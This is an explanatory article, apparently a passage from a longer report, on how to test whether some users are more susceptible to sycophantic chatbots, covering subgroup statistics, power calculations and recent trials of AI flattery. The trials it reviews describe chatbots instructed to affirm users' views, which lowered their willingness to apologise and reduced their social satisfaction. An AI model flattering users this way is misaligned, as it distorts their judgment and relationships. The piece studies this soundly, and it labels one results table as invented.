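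Researchers can rank people by any method, such as a clinician's judgement or a baseline risk score, as long as they test the ranking on people whose data they didn't use to build it. They can therefore compare different ways of deciding whom to protect. Yadlowsky and colleagues found robust evidence that effects varied between people in a large advertising trial, but no significant evidence of this in two trials of blood pressure treatment.

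Such checks matter because predicted effects often fail them. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025) applied 17 methods to two trials of aspirin after a stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. In the training data, patients predicted to be harmed by aspirin did worse with it. That pattern disappeared for every method in the test data from the same trials, so none of the predictions would have helped a doctor choose whom to treat. The methods may have failed partly because aspirin's effect hardly varied with the recorded traits.

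### Trials of chatbots and AI persuasion

Researchers have begun to use these methods in trials of AI systems. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned causal forests in advance for both of their trials, which had 1,007 and 894 participants, and summarised each forest by the linear relation between the estimated effect and each trait. Only familiarity with the subject remained statistically significant after correction for the number of traits tested. For each standard deviation increase in familiarity, the system's effect on how close a risk felt, compared with unrelated writing, was 0.36 standard deviations smaller in the first trial and 0.27 smaller in the second. The forests for this comparison also included some measures taken after the writing, which can distort such estimates.

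Their weaker results show why correction is needed. In the first trial, people with a stronger tendency to personal distress seemed to respond less than others when the comparison was unrelated writing. In the second, they seemed to respond more than others when the comparison was the expert's story. Both results had p-values below 0.02 before correction, but neither remained significant afterward.

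*Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) used a multi-arm causal forest to study messages encouraging people to save water and energy, and included tests of heterogeneity and calibration. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used interaction terms to study how language models changed people's minds about political proposals. After a pilot, the researchers preregistered their predictions and tested them on 1,523 new participants. Participants changed their views less when the model argued against their own party. The pilot had found the opposite, so publishing it alone would have identified the wrong group as easier to persuade.

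### Analysing a trial of sycophancy

A trial could have 4,000 people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot. Its two arms could follow Cheng and colleagues, who instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite. Their final sample was 800, which may be enough to detect an average effect, but detecting differences in effect between groups of users takes far more people.

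The researchers should first measure the traits that might matter, before the first message:

- How far each person already thinks they were in the right. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, advice from a sycophantic model narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings, so the starting point may affect even the direction of the shift.
- Loneliness, social isolation, emotional dependence on chatbots and problematic use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) used standard scales for all four as outcomes in a four-week trial with 981 participants, and the same scales could serve as traits if people complete them beforehand.
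- Age, current distress, general trust in AI and experience with chatbots.

Researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, such as the 1-to-7 rating of how far the person was in the right, and add a measure of behaviour, such as whether the person contacts the other party within a week. They should analyse everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, including people who abandon the conversation.

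Researchers also need to define the treatment precisely. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of assigning someone to a chatbot with a given configuration from the effect of a feature of the conversation, such as incivility. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the first effect directly. If lonely people shift more, researchers can score the transcripts to see whether the chatbot also praised them more. They shouldn't adjust the estimated effects for those scores, because the assigned model influenced the scores.

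The researchers could start by testing two or three preregistered interaction terms, such as those for starting conviction and loneliness. They would then train a causal forest on a random 2,000 participants, rank the other 2,000 by predicted effect, run the checks, and repeat this over 100 random divisions. The invented results below come from a single division in each of two such trials. The margins are for 95% confidence and assume a standard deviation of about 1.5 for ratings within each arm.

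| Quantity | Effects differ | Null result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average effect | 1.00 ± 0.13 | 1.00 ± 0.13 |
| β₂ | 0.80 ± 0.26 | 0.10 ± 0.44 |
| Effect on least affected fifth | 0.44 ± 0.29 | 0.96 ± 0.29 |
| Effect on most affected fifth | 1.56 ± 0.29 | 1.04 ± 0.29 |
| Gap between these fifths | 1.12 ± 0.42 | 0.08 ± 0.42 |
| AUTOC | 0.36 ± 0.13 | 0.03 ± 0.13 |

In the first trial, the sycophantic model affects the people identified using the forest over three times as much as others, and the researchers would next describe those people's traits. In the second, the sycophantic model clearly changes ratings, but the forest's ranking is no better than chance. A chart of that forest's predictions could still show effects ranging from about 0.4 to 1.6 points, so a researcher who published only the chart would seem to have found a vulnerable group.

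The null result does show that the true gap between the top and bottom fifths of this ranking is unlikely to exceed half a point. Researchers should decide whether half a point is small enough to ignore before they see the data. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) did this for average effects, counting a label as having no meaningful benefit only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. A trial of who is susceptible could set a similar limit for the gap between fifths.

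But a different ranking might have revealed a larger gap. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that these algorithms can miss real differences when there are many traits and few participants. The trait that matters may also be unmeasured, or too rare among volunteers for the forest to learn from.

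## Spurious and missed subgroup differences

Researchers looking for vulnerable users can report a spurious difference between groups, produced by chance or by their own choices, or miss a real one. Most ways of avoiding spurious differences make real ones easier to miss.

### How chance produces a vulnerable group

Suppose sycophancy affects everyone equally, and researchers test 20 traits for a difference in effect, counting any p-value below 0.05 as a finding. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

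1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

In practice traits overlap (lonely people are more often depressed, for instance), so false findings tend to occur together. This makes the chance of getting at least one somewhat lower, but the average number is still one.

Researchers also choose which outcome to analyse and where to divide a trait such as age. With three outcomes and two cut-offs per trait, 20 traits allow 120 tests. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 99.8%. They aren't, but the chance is still higher than with 20 tests. The statistics blog Data Colada gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who gets a p-value of 0.14, then splits the participants at the median of their fathers' ages and gets 0.048. *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case. Investigators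 in a breast cancer trial tried different cut-offs on a score of chromosomal instability and kept the one that gave the largest difference in the drug's effect, but the p-value was still 0.17.

The selected difference will also look large. In a trial with 800 people and 20 traits that each split the sample in half, the biggest of the 20 differences will exceed 0.30 standard deviations about half the time, even if no trait matters. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 0.30 standard deviations is 0.45 points, almost half the average effect in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

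### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known warning about subgroups comes from a trial of treatments for suspected heart attacks, in which the researchers also analysed the results by star sign. In *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither*, the ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988) randomly assigned 17,187 patients to a month of aspirin or placebo tablets, and separately to an infusion of either streptokinase, which dissolves clots, or a placebo. Within five weeks, 9.4% of patients assigned aspirin and 11.8% of those assigned placebo tablets had died of vascular causes.

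| Star sign | Change in odds of death with aspirin | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini or Libra | +9% | 13 |
| All others | −28% | 5 |
| Everyone | −23% | 4 |

Aspirin appears to work for ten star signs but not for Gemini or Libra. Testing the difference directly, instead of comparing two p-values, doesn't solve the problem here. The 37-point gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, √(13² + 5²) ≈ 14, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.008. But Gemini and Libra are not adjacent in the zodiac, and there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, so a gap this size is not surprising.

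The researchers included the analysis as a warning. They point out that the best estimate of aspirin's effect on Geminis is its effect on everybody. They found differences about as strong for diabetes and for a previous heart attack, and did not believe those either. For instance, aspirin clearly reduced the number of further attacks among patients who had already had one.

The medical results are more dangerous because a doctor could easily think of a reason why aspirin might fail in people with diabetes. Sycophancy research has the same problem. If a trial found that flattery sways lonely people more, readers would find that plausible, but they might be just as ready to believe that it sways them less, since lonely people may have learned to discount a chatbot's praise.

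### How subgroup claims in medicine have fared

*Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach et al., 2017) examined 117 claims of a difference between subgroups, made in the abstracts of 64 trials.

| Subgroup claims | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Made in the abstracts | 117 |
| Supported by a significant interaction test | 46 |
| … and planned in advance | 13 |
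| … and adjusted for multiple testing | 1 |
| … and followed by an attempt at confirmation | 5 |
| … and confirmed | 0 |

The last four rows are all subsets of the 46. Five attempts are too few to show that nearly all the claims were false, and some of the follow-up studies may have been too small to confirm a real difference. But the 71 claims without a significant interaction test had little support even in the data they came from.

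Other surveys had similar results. Sun, Briel and colleagues (2012), in *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials*, examined 207 trials that reported subgroup analyses, 64 of which claimed a subgroup effect on the main outcome. Of those 64, only four had correctly predicted the effect's direction, and only six had a significant interaction test. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* covers 379 cancer trials and rates most subgroup claims as having low or very low credibility. Regulators have nonetheless approved treatments based on subgroup results, sometimes despite the trial's overall result.

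Schandelmaier and colleagues describe a trial of carotid artery surgery in which investigators tested more than 20 traits and reported that patients taking low-dose aspirin benefited less. A later trial randomised the aspirin dose and found the opposite.

### How much effects vary in survey experiments

Medical trials may be a poor guide to persuasion. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) reanalysed 27 experiments, most of which tested how a message or piece of information changes social and political attitudes. Researchers had run each experiment twice, once on a nationally representative sample of Americans and once on paid participants from the website Mechanical Turk. Coppock and colleagues estimated the effects in up to 16 groups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party.

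Within each experiment, most group effects were close to the average. The groups that seemed unusually responsive in one sample mostly did not seem so in the other, as expected if the differences were largely noise. In 393 comparisons of the same group across the two samples, none showed a significant positive effect in one and a significant negative effect in the other. Coppock and colleagues conclude that people generally respond to such treatments in much the same way, and that readers should be more suspicious of claims to the contrary.

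This makes large demographic differences in susceptibility to sycophancy less likely, but it is weaker evidence about loneliness, distress or a disposition to psychosis, which the analysis did not include. Participants in a survey experiment also typically read the same text, whereas a chatbot adapts its flattery to the user. Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that their categories were coarse (race was only "white" or "nonwhite") and that their subgroups were fairly small.

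The published paper refers to 101,745 survey responses. *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* explains that this figure counts everyone in each wave of a survey, including people not assigned to the experiment in question. The analyses used 69,599 observations, or about 1,300 per experiment. The correction did not change the estimates.

### What a trial of 800 people can detect

Power is the chance that a trial produces a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. For 80% power, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and 80% of estimates pass that threshold when the true effect is 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

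Take 800 people in two equal arms, and let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome. The average effect is the difference between two means of 400 people each, so its standard error is

√(σ²/400 + σ²/400) = 0.071σ

Multiplying by 2.8 gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.20σ. A difference in effect between two equal halves of the sample involves four means of 200 people each:

√(4 × σ²/200) = 0.141σ

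The smallest detectable difference is therefore 0.40σ, twice as large. More generally, if a share q of the N participants belongs to the group of interest, the standard error of the difference between that group and everyone else is

2σ / √(N × q × (1 − q))

This grows quickly as the group gets smaller.

| What the trial estimates | People per arm in the smaller group | Smallest detectable with 800 people (SDs) | People needed to detect 0.2 SDs |
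| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average effect | – | 0.20 | 780 |
| Difference between two equal halves | 200 | 0.40 | 3,100 |
| Difference between a 10% group and the rest | 40 | 0.66 | 8,700 |
| Difference between a 1% group and the rest | 4 | 2.0 | 79,000 |

The last row is optimistic, because random assignment could easily split eight people unevenly between the arms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. A trial of 800 people would include, on average, less than one person with a condition that rare.

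If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the four limits are about 0.3, 0.6, 1 and 3 points. An 800-person trial would almost certainly detect the 5-point shifts in the concentrated population described earlier, if the researchers had recorded the trait that distinguishes the affected tenth. But if the sycophantic model moved a tenth of people by 1.5 points and everyone else by 1 point, the trial would miss the difference about 70% of the time. This limits what we can infer from the null results in sycophancy trials of about that size. The survey experiments had a similar limit. With 1,300 observations, a single experiment has 80% power to detect a difference between equal halves only if the difference is at least about 0.31 standard deviations, though a consistent pattern across 27 pairs is stronger evidence than any one pair.

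### Why an interaction can take 16 times the sample

In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2018) combines the doubled standard error with the assumption that the difference between groups is half as large as the average effect. Suppose a study has 800 participants, half of them lonely, and the sycophantic model shifts lonely people by 0.25 standard deviations and others by 0.15. The average effect is 0.20 and the difference is 0.10. Because the standard error of the difference is twice that of the average, the difference is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.8 for the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the study would need 4² = 16 times as many people, or 12,800, for the difference to be 2.8 standard errors from zero.

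The factor depends on the assumption, as Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction, explained*, sets out:

| Effect on lonely people (SDs) | Effect on others (SDs) | Difference relative to average effect | Sample needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | half | 12,800 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | equal | 3,200 |
| 0.40 | 0 | double | 800 |

Gelman considers the top row a reasonable starting point because an effect called a "main effect" should be fairly stable. Some of his readers disagree. Someone who thinks sycophancy affects only a particular group is predicting something like the bottom row, which is much easier to test. A moderate-sized trial can therefore provide evidence against the claim that only lonely people are susceptible, without settling whether they are somewhat more susceptible than others.

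In the top-row case, a trial of 800 people would detect the difference only about 10% of the time. The true difference is 0.10, but an estimate has to reach 0.28 to be significant, so significant estimates are more than three times too large on average. About 4% of them also have the wrong sign. Gelman thinks researchers should stop expecting near-certainty about interactions, not stop looking at them. He also warns against using interactions as an "escape valve" when the main effect fails to appear, a temptation that could easily arise in a trial of a warning label that made no difference on average.

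### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection is to test fewer traits. With three traits chosen in advance, the chance of a false finding falls from 64% to 14%. If the researchers also predict the direction of each difference and count only results that match, it falls to about 7%. They then can't confirm an effect of a trait they didn't think of, but they can still explore other traits if they label the results as exploratory.

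Researchers can instead test all 20 traits but require stronger evidence, for example by controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. In the usual procedure, they sort the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compare the k-th with 0.05 × k/20. They find the last one that falls below its limit, then report that trait and every trait with a smaller p-value. If only one trait matters, its p-value will generally have to be below 0.0025. That stricter threshold raises the smallest detectable difference between halves of an 800-person sample from 0.40 to 0.55 standard deviations. Schandelmaier and colleagues note that all adjustments for multiple testing reduce power.

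Shrinkage corrects the exaggeration. A multilevel model pulls each group's estimated effect towards the overall average, as in the earlier estimate for Maria, and most strongly where the data are thin. In a simple version,

shrunken difference = estimated difference × s² / (s² + SE²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true differences and SE is the standard error of the estimate. Suppose s is 0.1. An estimated difference of 0.30 between two halves, with a standard error of 0.14, shrinks to 0.10. The ISIS-2 researchers recommended the same principle when they advised giving the overall result more weight than the data from an outlying subgroup. But with the same s, a measured difference of 2 standard deviations in a 1% group would shrink to just 0.04. If a few people really are affected far more than everyone else, this model would all but erase them. Analysts can allow for rare, extreme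 groups, but then have to decide how plausible such groups are before seeing much data on them.

Oversampling works better for rare groups that researchers can identify in advance. If half of the 800 participants come from the 1% group, the smallest detectable difference drops from 2.0 to 0.40. Finding those 400 people could mean screening 40,000. The sample also no longer resembles the population, so researchers have to reweight it to estimate the average effect, which raises the smallest average effect they can detect from 0.20 to about 0.28.

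Pooling individual records from several trials increases the sample size without new recruitment. Ten trials of 800 people could detect a difference of 0.21 between a group making up 10% of the sample and the rest, compared with 0.66 for one trial. For example, the ISIS-2 protocol had named the delay before treatment as the most important subgroup question for streptokinase. The drug cut the odds of death by 35% in patients treated within 4 hours, 16% at 5 to 12 hours and 21% at 13 to 24 hours, but these estimates were too imprecise to show a clear pattern. When the researchers added other trials, the reduction was 31% within 3 hours and 14% after 6 hours, a significant difference.

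Pooling can create false differences too. Suppose one trial uses a mildly sycophantic model that shifts everyone by 0.5 points, and another of the same size uses a stronger one that shifts everyone by 1.5. If 80% of participants in the mild trial are under 30, but only 20% in the other, the pooled effect is 0.7 points for the young and 1.3 for the rest, though age made no difference in either trial. Analysts can avoid this by comparing age groups within each trial before combining the results. *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis* cites a review of studies from 2011 to 2014 in which most of those that described their methods well enough to judge had not correctly separated differences within trials from differences between them. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* adds that real differences are typically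 modest and that variation between trials further reduces the power to detect them. Trials of sycophancy would also have to measure traits in the same way, which is easier to arrange before they start.

Replication is the most convincing check. Testing a trait on held-out participants guards against a chance pattern in one half of the data, but a new trial also tests whether the difference holds for other participants and another chatbot. The new trial usually has to be larger than the original. If the true difference is 0.10 but the first trial reported 0.34, researchers who planned around that estimate would recruit about 1,100 people for 80% power. Their actual power would be about 13%, and they would probably conclude that a real difference was false.

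### The ICEMAN criteria

Researchers replicate so few subgroup claims that readers need another way to judge them. In *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) describe building ICEMAN from 36 criteria in earlier publications, with a panel of experts and 17 test users. The user first names one outcome, one effect measure and one modifier, and checks that researchers measured the modifier before or at random assignment. For a single trial, the user then answers five questions.

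| Question | Strongest answer in favour | Strongest answer against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the researchers predict the direction? | Correctly, in a prior protocol | Only afterwards, or wrongly |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | A closely related trial found it | Earlier evidence points the other way |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | p of 0.005 or less | p above 0.05 |
| Did they test few modifiers? | Three or fewer, with a protocol, or they adjusted for the number | More than ten without adjustment, or an openly exploratory search |
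| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | They used the full range of the trait | They chose the cut-off that fitted best |

Each question also has two intermediate answers. The user then rates the claim's credibility as very low, low, moderate or high, which correspond roughly to a chance of under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or over 75% that the difference is real. One answer strongly against the claim usually limits the rating to moderate, and two usually limit it to low. For the lower two ratings, the manual recommends using the overall effect for every group.

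Suppose a trial finds that sycophancy affects lonely people more, with an interaction p-value of 0.03. The researchers predicted this in their protocol, tested two modifiers and used the full loneliness score, but no earlier trial had tested the same interaction. The lack of earlier evidence and the middling p-value both count mildly against the claim, so its credibility is moderate at most. If the researchers had instead tested 20 traits and tried several cut-offs to find the same p-value, the claim's credibility would be low or very low.

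Even a very small p-value does not establish that a subgroup difference is real. In a trial of tranexamic acid for bleeding after injury, the drug reduced the risk of death from bleeding by 32% when patients received it within an hour but seemed to raise it by 44% after three hours. The interaction p-value was below 0.0001, but Schandelmaier and colleagues rate the subgroup claim as only moderately credible, partly because no earlier trial had shown the same pattern.

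ICEMAN's developers admit that its thresholds are arbitrary and that their experts argued over the p-values. They also doubt there will ever be enough replications to check whether claims rated "moderate" are true 50% to 75% of the time. ICEMAN's core questions may not cover everything that matters when an algorithm such as a causal forest finds the subgroup. The tool applies only to claims that a difference exists. A claim that nearly everyone is equally susceptible needs different criteria, above all evidence that the study could have detected a difference large enough to matter.

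### What a false finding costs

The first large trial of aspirin after a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke, suggested that the drug prevented strokes in men but not in women. According to Schandelmaier and colleagues, many doctors therefore withheld aspirin from women with cerebrovascular disease for years. Later studies did not find this difference.

A false finding about sycophancy could do similar damage. If researchers wrongly named lonely people as the vulnerable group, developers might give them a more restricted chatbot, and friends might take a lonely person's side of a quarrel less seriously because that person had discussed it with a chatbot. Lonely people might also hide their loneliness to avoid being thought gullible. Everyone else would go unprotected and would have a reason to trust flattering replies.

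Missing a real difference can also do harm, though perhaps far more or less than acting on a spurious one. The ISIS-2 researchers estimated that using streptokinase where it could not help might cause one or two unnecessary deaths per 1,000 patients, while withholding streptokinase and aspirin where they could help might cause about 50. They therefore preferred to assume that the benefit extended to subgroups whose own results were inconclusive. The same reasoning would favour protecting all users from sycophancy until there is good evidence that some don't need protection, provided that a franker model does little harm to users who were never at risk.

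## What experiments show about who is affected

Since 2025, researchers have run several large randomised trials of sycophancy, mainly to measure its average effects. In many of them, they also tested whether some users reacted more strongly than others. The answers depend on whether they compared the sycophantic model with a model that criticises the user, a neutral model, an ordinary chatbot or no chatbot.

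### Affirmation compared with criticism

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two of them used the imagined disputes described earlier. In one dispute, a man had announced his wife's pregnancy at a Christmas gathering at his brother's home, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a single reply, which said either that they had done nothing wrong or that they were in the wrong. One of these experiments also varied the reply's tone (warm and chatty, or machine-like), and the other varied whether the researchers attributed the reply to a person or to an AI system. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat with a chatbot over eight turns.

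Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the mean ratings were with the sycophantic model.

| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Making amends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
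| Imagined dispute, stated author varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

All six differences were statistically significant. The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people have already thought about their own quarrels and are harder to persuade.

Comparing a sycophantic model with a critical one makes it harder to identify vulnerable users. Suppose Ben and Carla would both give a rating of 4 before chatting. Ben would give a 5 after affirmation and a 4 after criticism, while Carla would give a 4 after affirmation and a 3 after criticism. The measured effect is 1 point for each of them, although affirmation changed only Ben's rating. A trait common among people like Carla would look like a marker of susceptibility to sycophancy, but replacing the sycophantic model with a neutral one might not help her.

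### Attitudes to AI and perceived objectivity

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effect of sycophancy varied with age, gender, race, personality, familiarity with AI and attitudes to AI. After correction for the number of tests, only attitudes to AI mattered, and only for one outcome. In the experiment that varied tone, sycophancy raised ratings of being in the right by an extra 0.30 points for each one-unit increase in a score for positive attitudes to AI (q = 0.002, where q is the p-value adjusted for the false discovery rate). In the live experiment, the same interaction had a p-value of 0.08 before correction and was far from significant after it.

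In an earlier version of the paper, which covers these two experiments, Cheng and colleagues list five interactions with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05 for the two outcomes above. Judging from the q-values, they tested about 22 interactions per outcome.

| Trait | Outcome | Experiment | Change in the effect | Standard error | q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude to AI | Being in the right | Tone varied | +0.31 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
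| Attitude to AI | Making amends | Tone varied | −0.21 | 0.07 | 0.051 |
| Attitude to AI | Making amends | Live | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Non-binary gender | Making amends | Tone varied | −2.64 | 0.87 | 0.051 |
| Use of AI | Making amends | Tone varied | +0.29 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The fourth row shows how unreliable estimates for small groups are. Only ten of the 804 participants described themselves as non-binary, and sycophancy is estimated to have lowered their willingness to make amends by 2.6 points more than women's, on a scale with a range of 6.

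In both experiments, sycophancy reduced willingness to make amends more among people who viewed AI favourably, and the two estimates are almost identical. Neither estimate alone passes the correction for multiple tests, but their weighted average is −0.20 with a standard error of about 0.05, which would be hard to attribute to chance even after 44 tests. The researchers say that the moderation they found for a different outcome, ratings of being in the right, did not replicate in the live chat.

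Participants reported their attitudes to AI after reading the reply or finishing the chat. As in the earlier example of trust, this timing could produce the pattern in the table even if prior attitudes made no difference. The questions were about AI in general, so a single conversation may not have changed the answers much, but only a trial that asks the questions beforehand can show whether prior attitudes matter.

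The same problem is worse for perceived objectivity, because participants were judging the reply they had just read. In the experiment that varied the stated author, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, by 0.72 points for being in the right and 0.52 points for making amends.

Random assignment gives a cleaner test of whether trust makes people susceptible. Participants rated the same replies as more trustworthy and of higher quality when they believed a person had written them, but the stated author did not significantly change the effect of sycophancy on either outcome. Being more sceptical of AI advice therefore gave them no detectable protection, and neither did a machine-like tone. A warm tone changed the effect of sycophancy on ratings of being in the right by −0.07 points (95% confidence interval −0.51 to 0.38). Tone could still change that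 effect by up to half a point, about a quarter of its size.

### Whether almost anyone is susceptible

In the earlier version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues inferred that "anyone" can be susceptible to sycophantic AI, which they changed to "almost anyone" in the published version. In both versions, they based this on the finding that the estimated effect of sycophancy changed little when they controlled for participants' traits and added interaction terms.

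Controlling for a trait can leave the estimated average effect unchanged even if the trait strongly modifies that effect, as in the earlier loneliness example. Adding an interaction term can also leave the estimate unchanged. If an analyst codes lonely people as +½ and others as −½, the main estimate in that example is still 1 point, and the larger shift among lonely people appears only in the interaction term.

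The interaction terms are relevant evidence, but they are imprecise. The confidence intervals from the live experiment imply that, for a trait that splits the sample in half, the experiment had 80% power to detect a difference in effect between the halves of about 0.64 points for being in the right and 0.76 for making amends. The average effect on making amends was only 0.49 points. If sycophancy had reduced willingness to make amends by 0.74 points in one half of the sample and 0.25 in the other, the experiment would have had a 44% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 11% with a correction for about 20 tests. The chance would have been lower still for smaller groups, and these tests could not detect a badly affected minority whose distinguishing trait nobody recorded.

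The averages do rule out one possibility, however. Nobody's rating can rise by more than 6 points on a scale from 1 to 7. If a share s of participants rated themselves higher because of the sycophantic model, the average effect can't exceed 6s, so

s ≥ 1.04 / 6 = 0.17

At least one in six participants in the live experiment must therefore have given a higher rating than they would have after talking with the critical model. Allowing for sampling error lowers this to about one in seven. The minimum is 34% in the experiment that varied tone and 26% in the one that varied the stated author. These figures assume that everyone affected moved from one end of the scale to the other and that nobody moved in the opposite direction, so the true shares are probably much higher. The letters that participants wrote also show that the sycophantic reply made at least a quarter of the writers less likely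 to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues are right that sycophancy's effect on how people judge a quarrel isn't confined to a tiny group, such as people with psychosis. But their results don't show whether it affects a fifth of people, half or nearly all. They also don't show whether some of those people responded to the criticism rather than the flattery.

### A neutral comparison over three weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic and neutral replies from language models in five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. Because these models tend to agree with users, telling one to be neutral might not have been enough. The researchers therefore used a second request to a model to remove any validating language from each neutral draft. The effects below are in standard deviations (SDs).

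| What participants did | People | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated the support they wanted from people and from AI | 228 | They wanted more emotional support (0.77) and recognition of their strengths (0.64) from people |
| Discussed a personal situation with one chatbot | 391 | The sycophantic chatbot gave more emotional support (0.54) and recognition (0.73) than the neutral one |
| Did the same, then imagined discussing it with someone close | 592 | After the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18) |
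| Had 12 conversations over three weeks, or none | 1,364 | Users of the sycophantic chatbot leaned more towards asking AI for advice (0.19) and were less satisfied with their social life (0.20) than users of the neutral one |
| Tried three chatbots and chose one | 500 | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |

The three-week effects are small. Mean satisfaction with real-world social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 among users of the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 among users of the neutral one. The two groups did not differ detectably in time spent with others or in intellectual humility.

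This trial also included a chatbot that challenged users, which helps separate the effect of affirmation from that of criticism. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. In an additional study of 1,099 people, participants did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, after a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot.

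These results suggest that much of the shift in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues may have come from the critical model. They don't prove it, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as believing one is right. And if users interpret neutral replies as approval, comparing the two chatbots would understate the effect of affirmation.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the effects of sycophancy "did not concentrate" among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or higher prior trust in AI, and that it can affect even the median user. In the three-week trial, none of these three traits significantly changed any primary outcome. The single-conversation studies also found no significant differences by how often people used AI or how close they were to the person they would normally ask for advice. These tests were planned in advance, which reduces the risk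 of false positives but doesn't make them better at detecting real differences.

The trial split 1,364 people into four groups of about 341. By the same arithmetic as for a trial of 800 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.21 SDs, which is about the size of the effects it found. A difference in effect between two halves of the sample, such as people with weaker and stronger social ties, would have to be 0.43 SDs for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it, which is more than twice the average effect.

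| Effect with weaker ties (SDs) | Effect with stronger ties (SDs) | Average effect (SDs) | Chance of detecting the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 26% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 74% |

Sycophancy could therefore have affected people with weaker ties three times as much as others, and the trial would probably have missed it. Using each person's full score instead of splitting people into two halves makes differences easier to detect. Even then, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the effect would have to roughly double for someone one standard deviation above the mean on a trait and vanish for someone one standard deviation below it. Adjusting for people's initial answers may have made some of the estimates a little more precise than these figures imply.

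The trial is more informative about extreme concentration. If the whole effect had fallen on the most isolated tenth of participants, their satisfaction would have dropped by about 2 standard deviations, and comparing that tenth with everyone else would almost certainly have revealed it. But the claim about the median user doesn't follow from an average, because in the concentrated population described at the beginning, the average effect was half a point and the effect on the median user was zero.

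### Everyday decisions and frequent users

In both sets of trials so far, everyone in the main comparisons talked with an AI model or read a reply. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also shows what people do without either. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a pool of 30, and before each decision they said which of two options they leaned toward. The researchers measured whether talking with a chatbot widened or narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions.

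Most of the 249 experts surveyed expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap between users' decisions. An ordinary chatbot narrowed it by about a fifth of a standard deviation, even though 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the user's leaning. When the researchers told the chatbot to help users feel confident in their leaning, that share rose to 77% and the narrowing almost disappeared. Compared with no chatbot, this more sycophantic version did not push users' decisions apart, but it widened the gap in how sure they were of their own side by 0.12 standard deviations.

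The direction of a person's leaning is the clearest effect modifier in any of these trials. The ordinary chatbot moved people who leaned towards a higher number down by 0.11 standard deviations and people who leaned towards a lower number up by 0.10. These shifts nearly cancel out when averaged over everyone, so researchers who had not asked about leanings would have concluded that the chatbot hardly affected decisions. Leaning doesn't identify a vulnerable type of person, though, because the same participant may lean towards a higher number in one task and a lower one in the next.

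The researchers also tested whether people who use AI more often are more easily misled. The table shows how much each chatbot changed the gap between decisions, in standard deviations, compared with no chatbot. Negative values mean the gap narrowed.

| Participants | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot | Effect of the extra sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use AI at least weekly (1,029) | −0.26 | −0.03 | +0.23 |
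| Use AI less often (481) | −0.10 | −0.03 | +0.06 |

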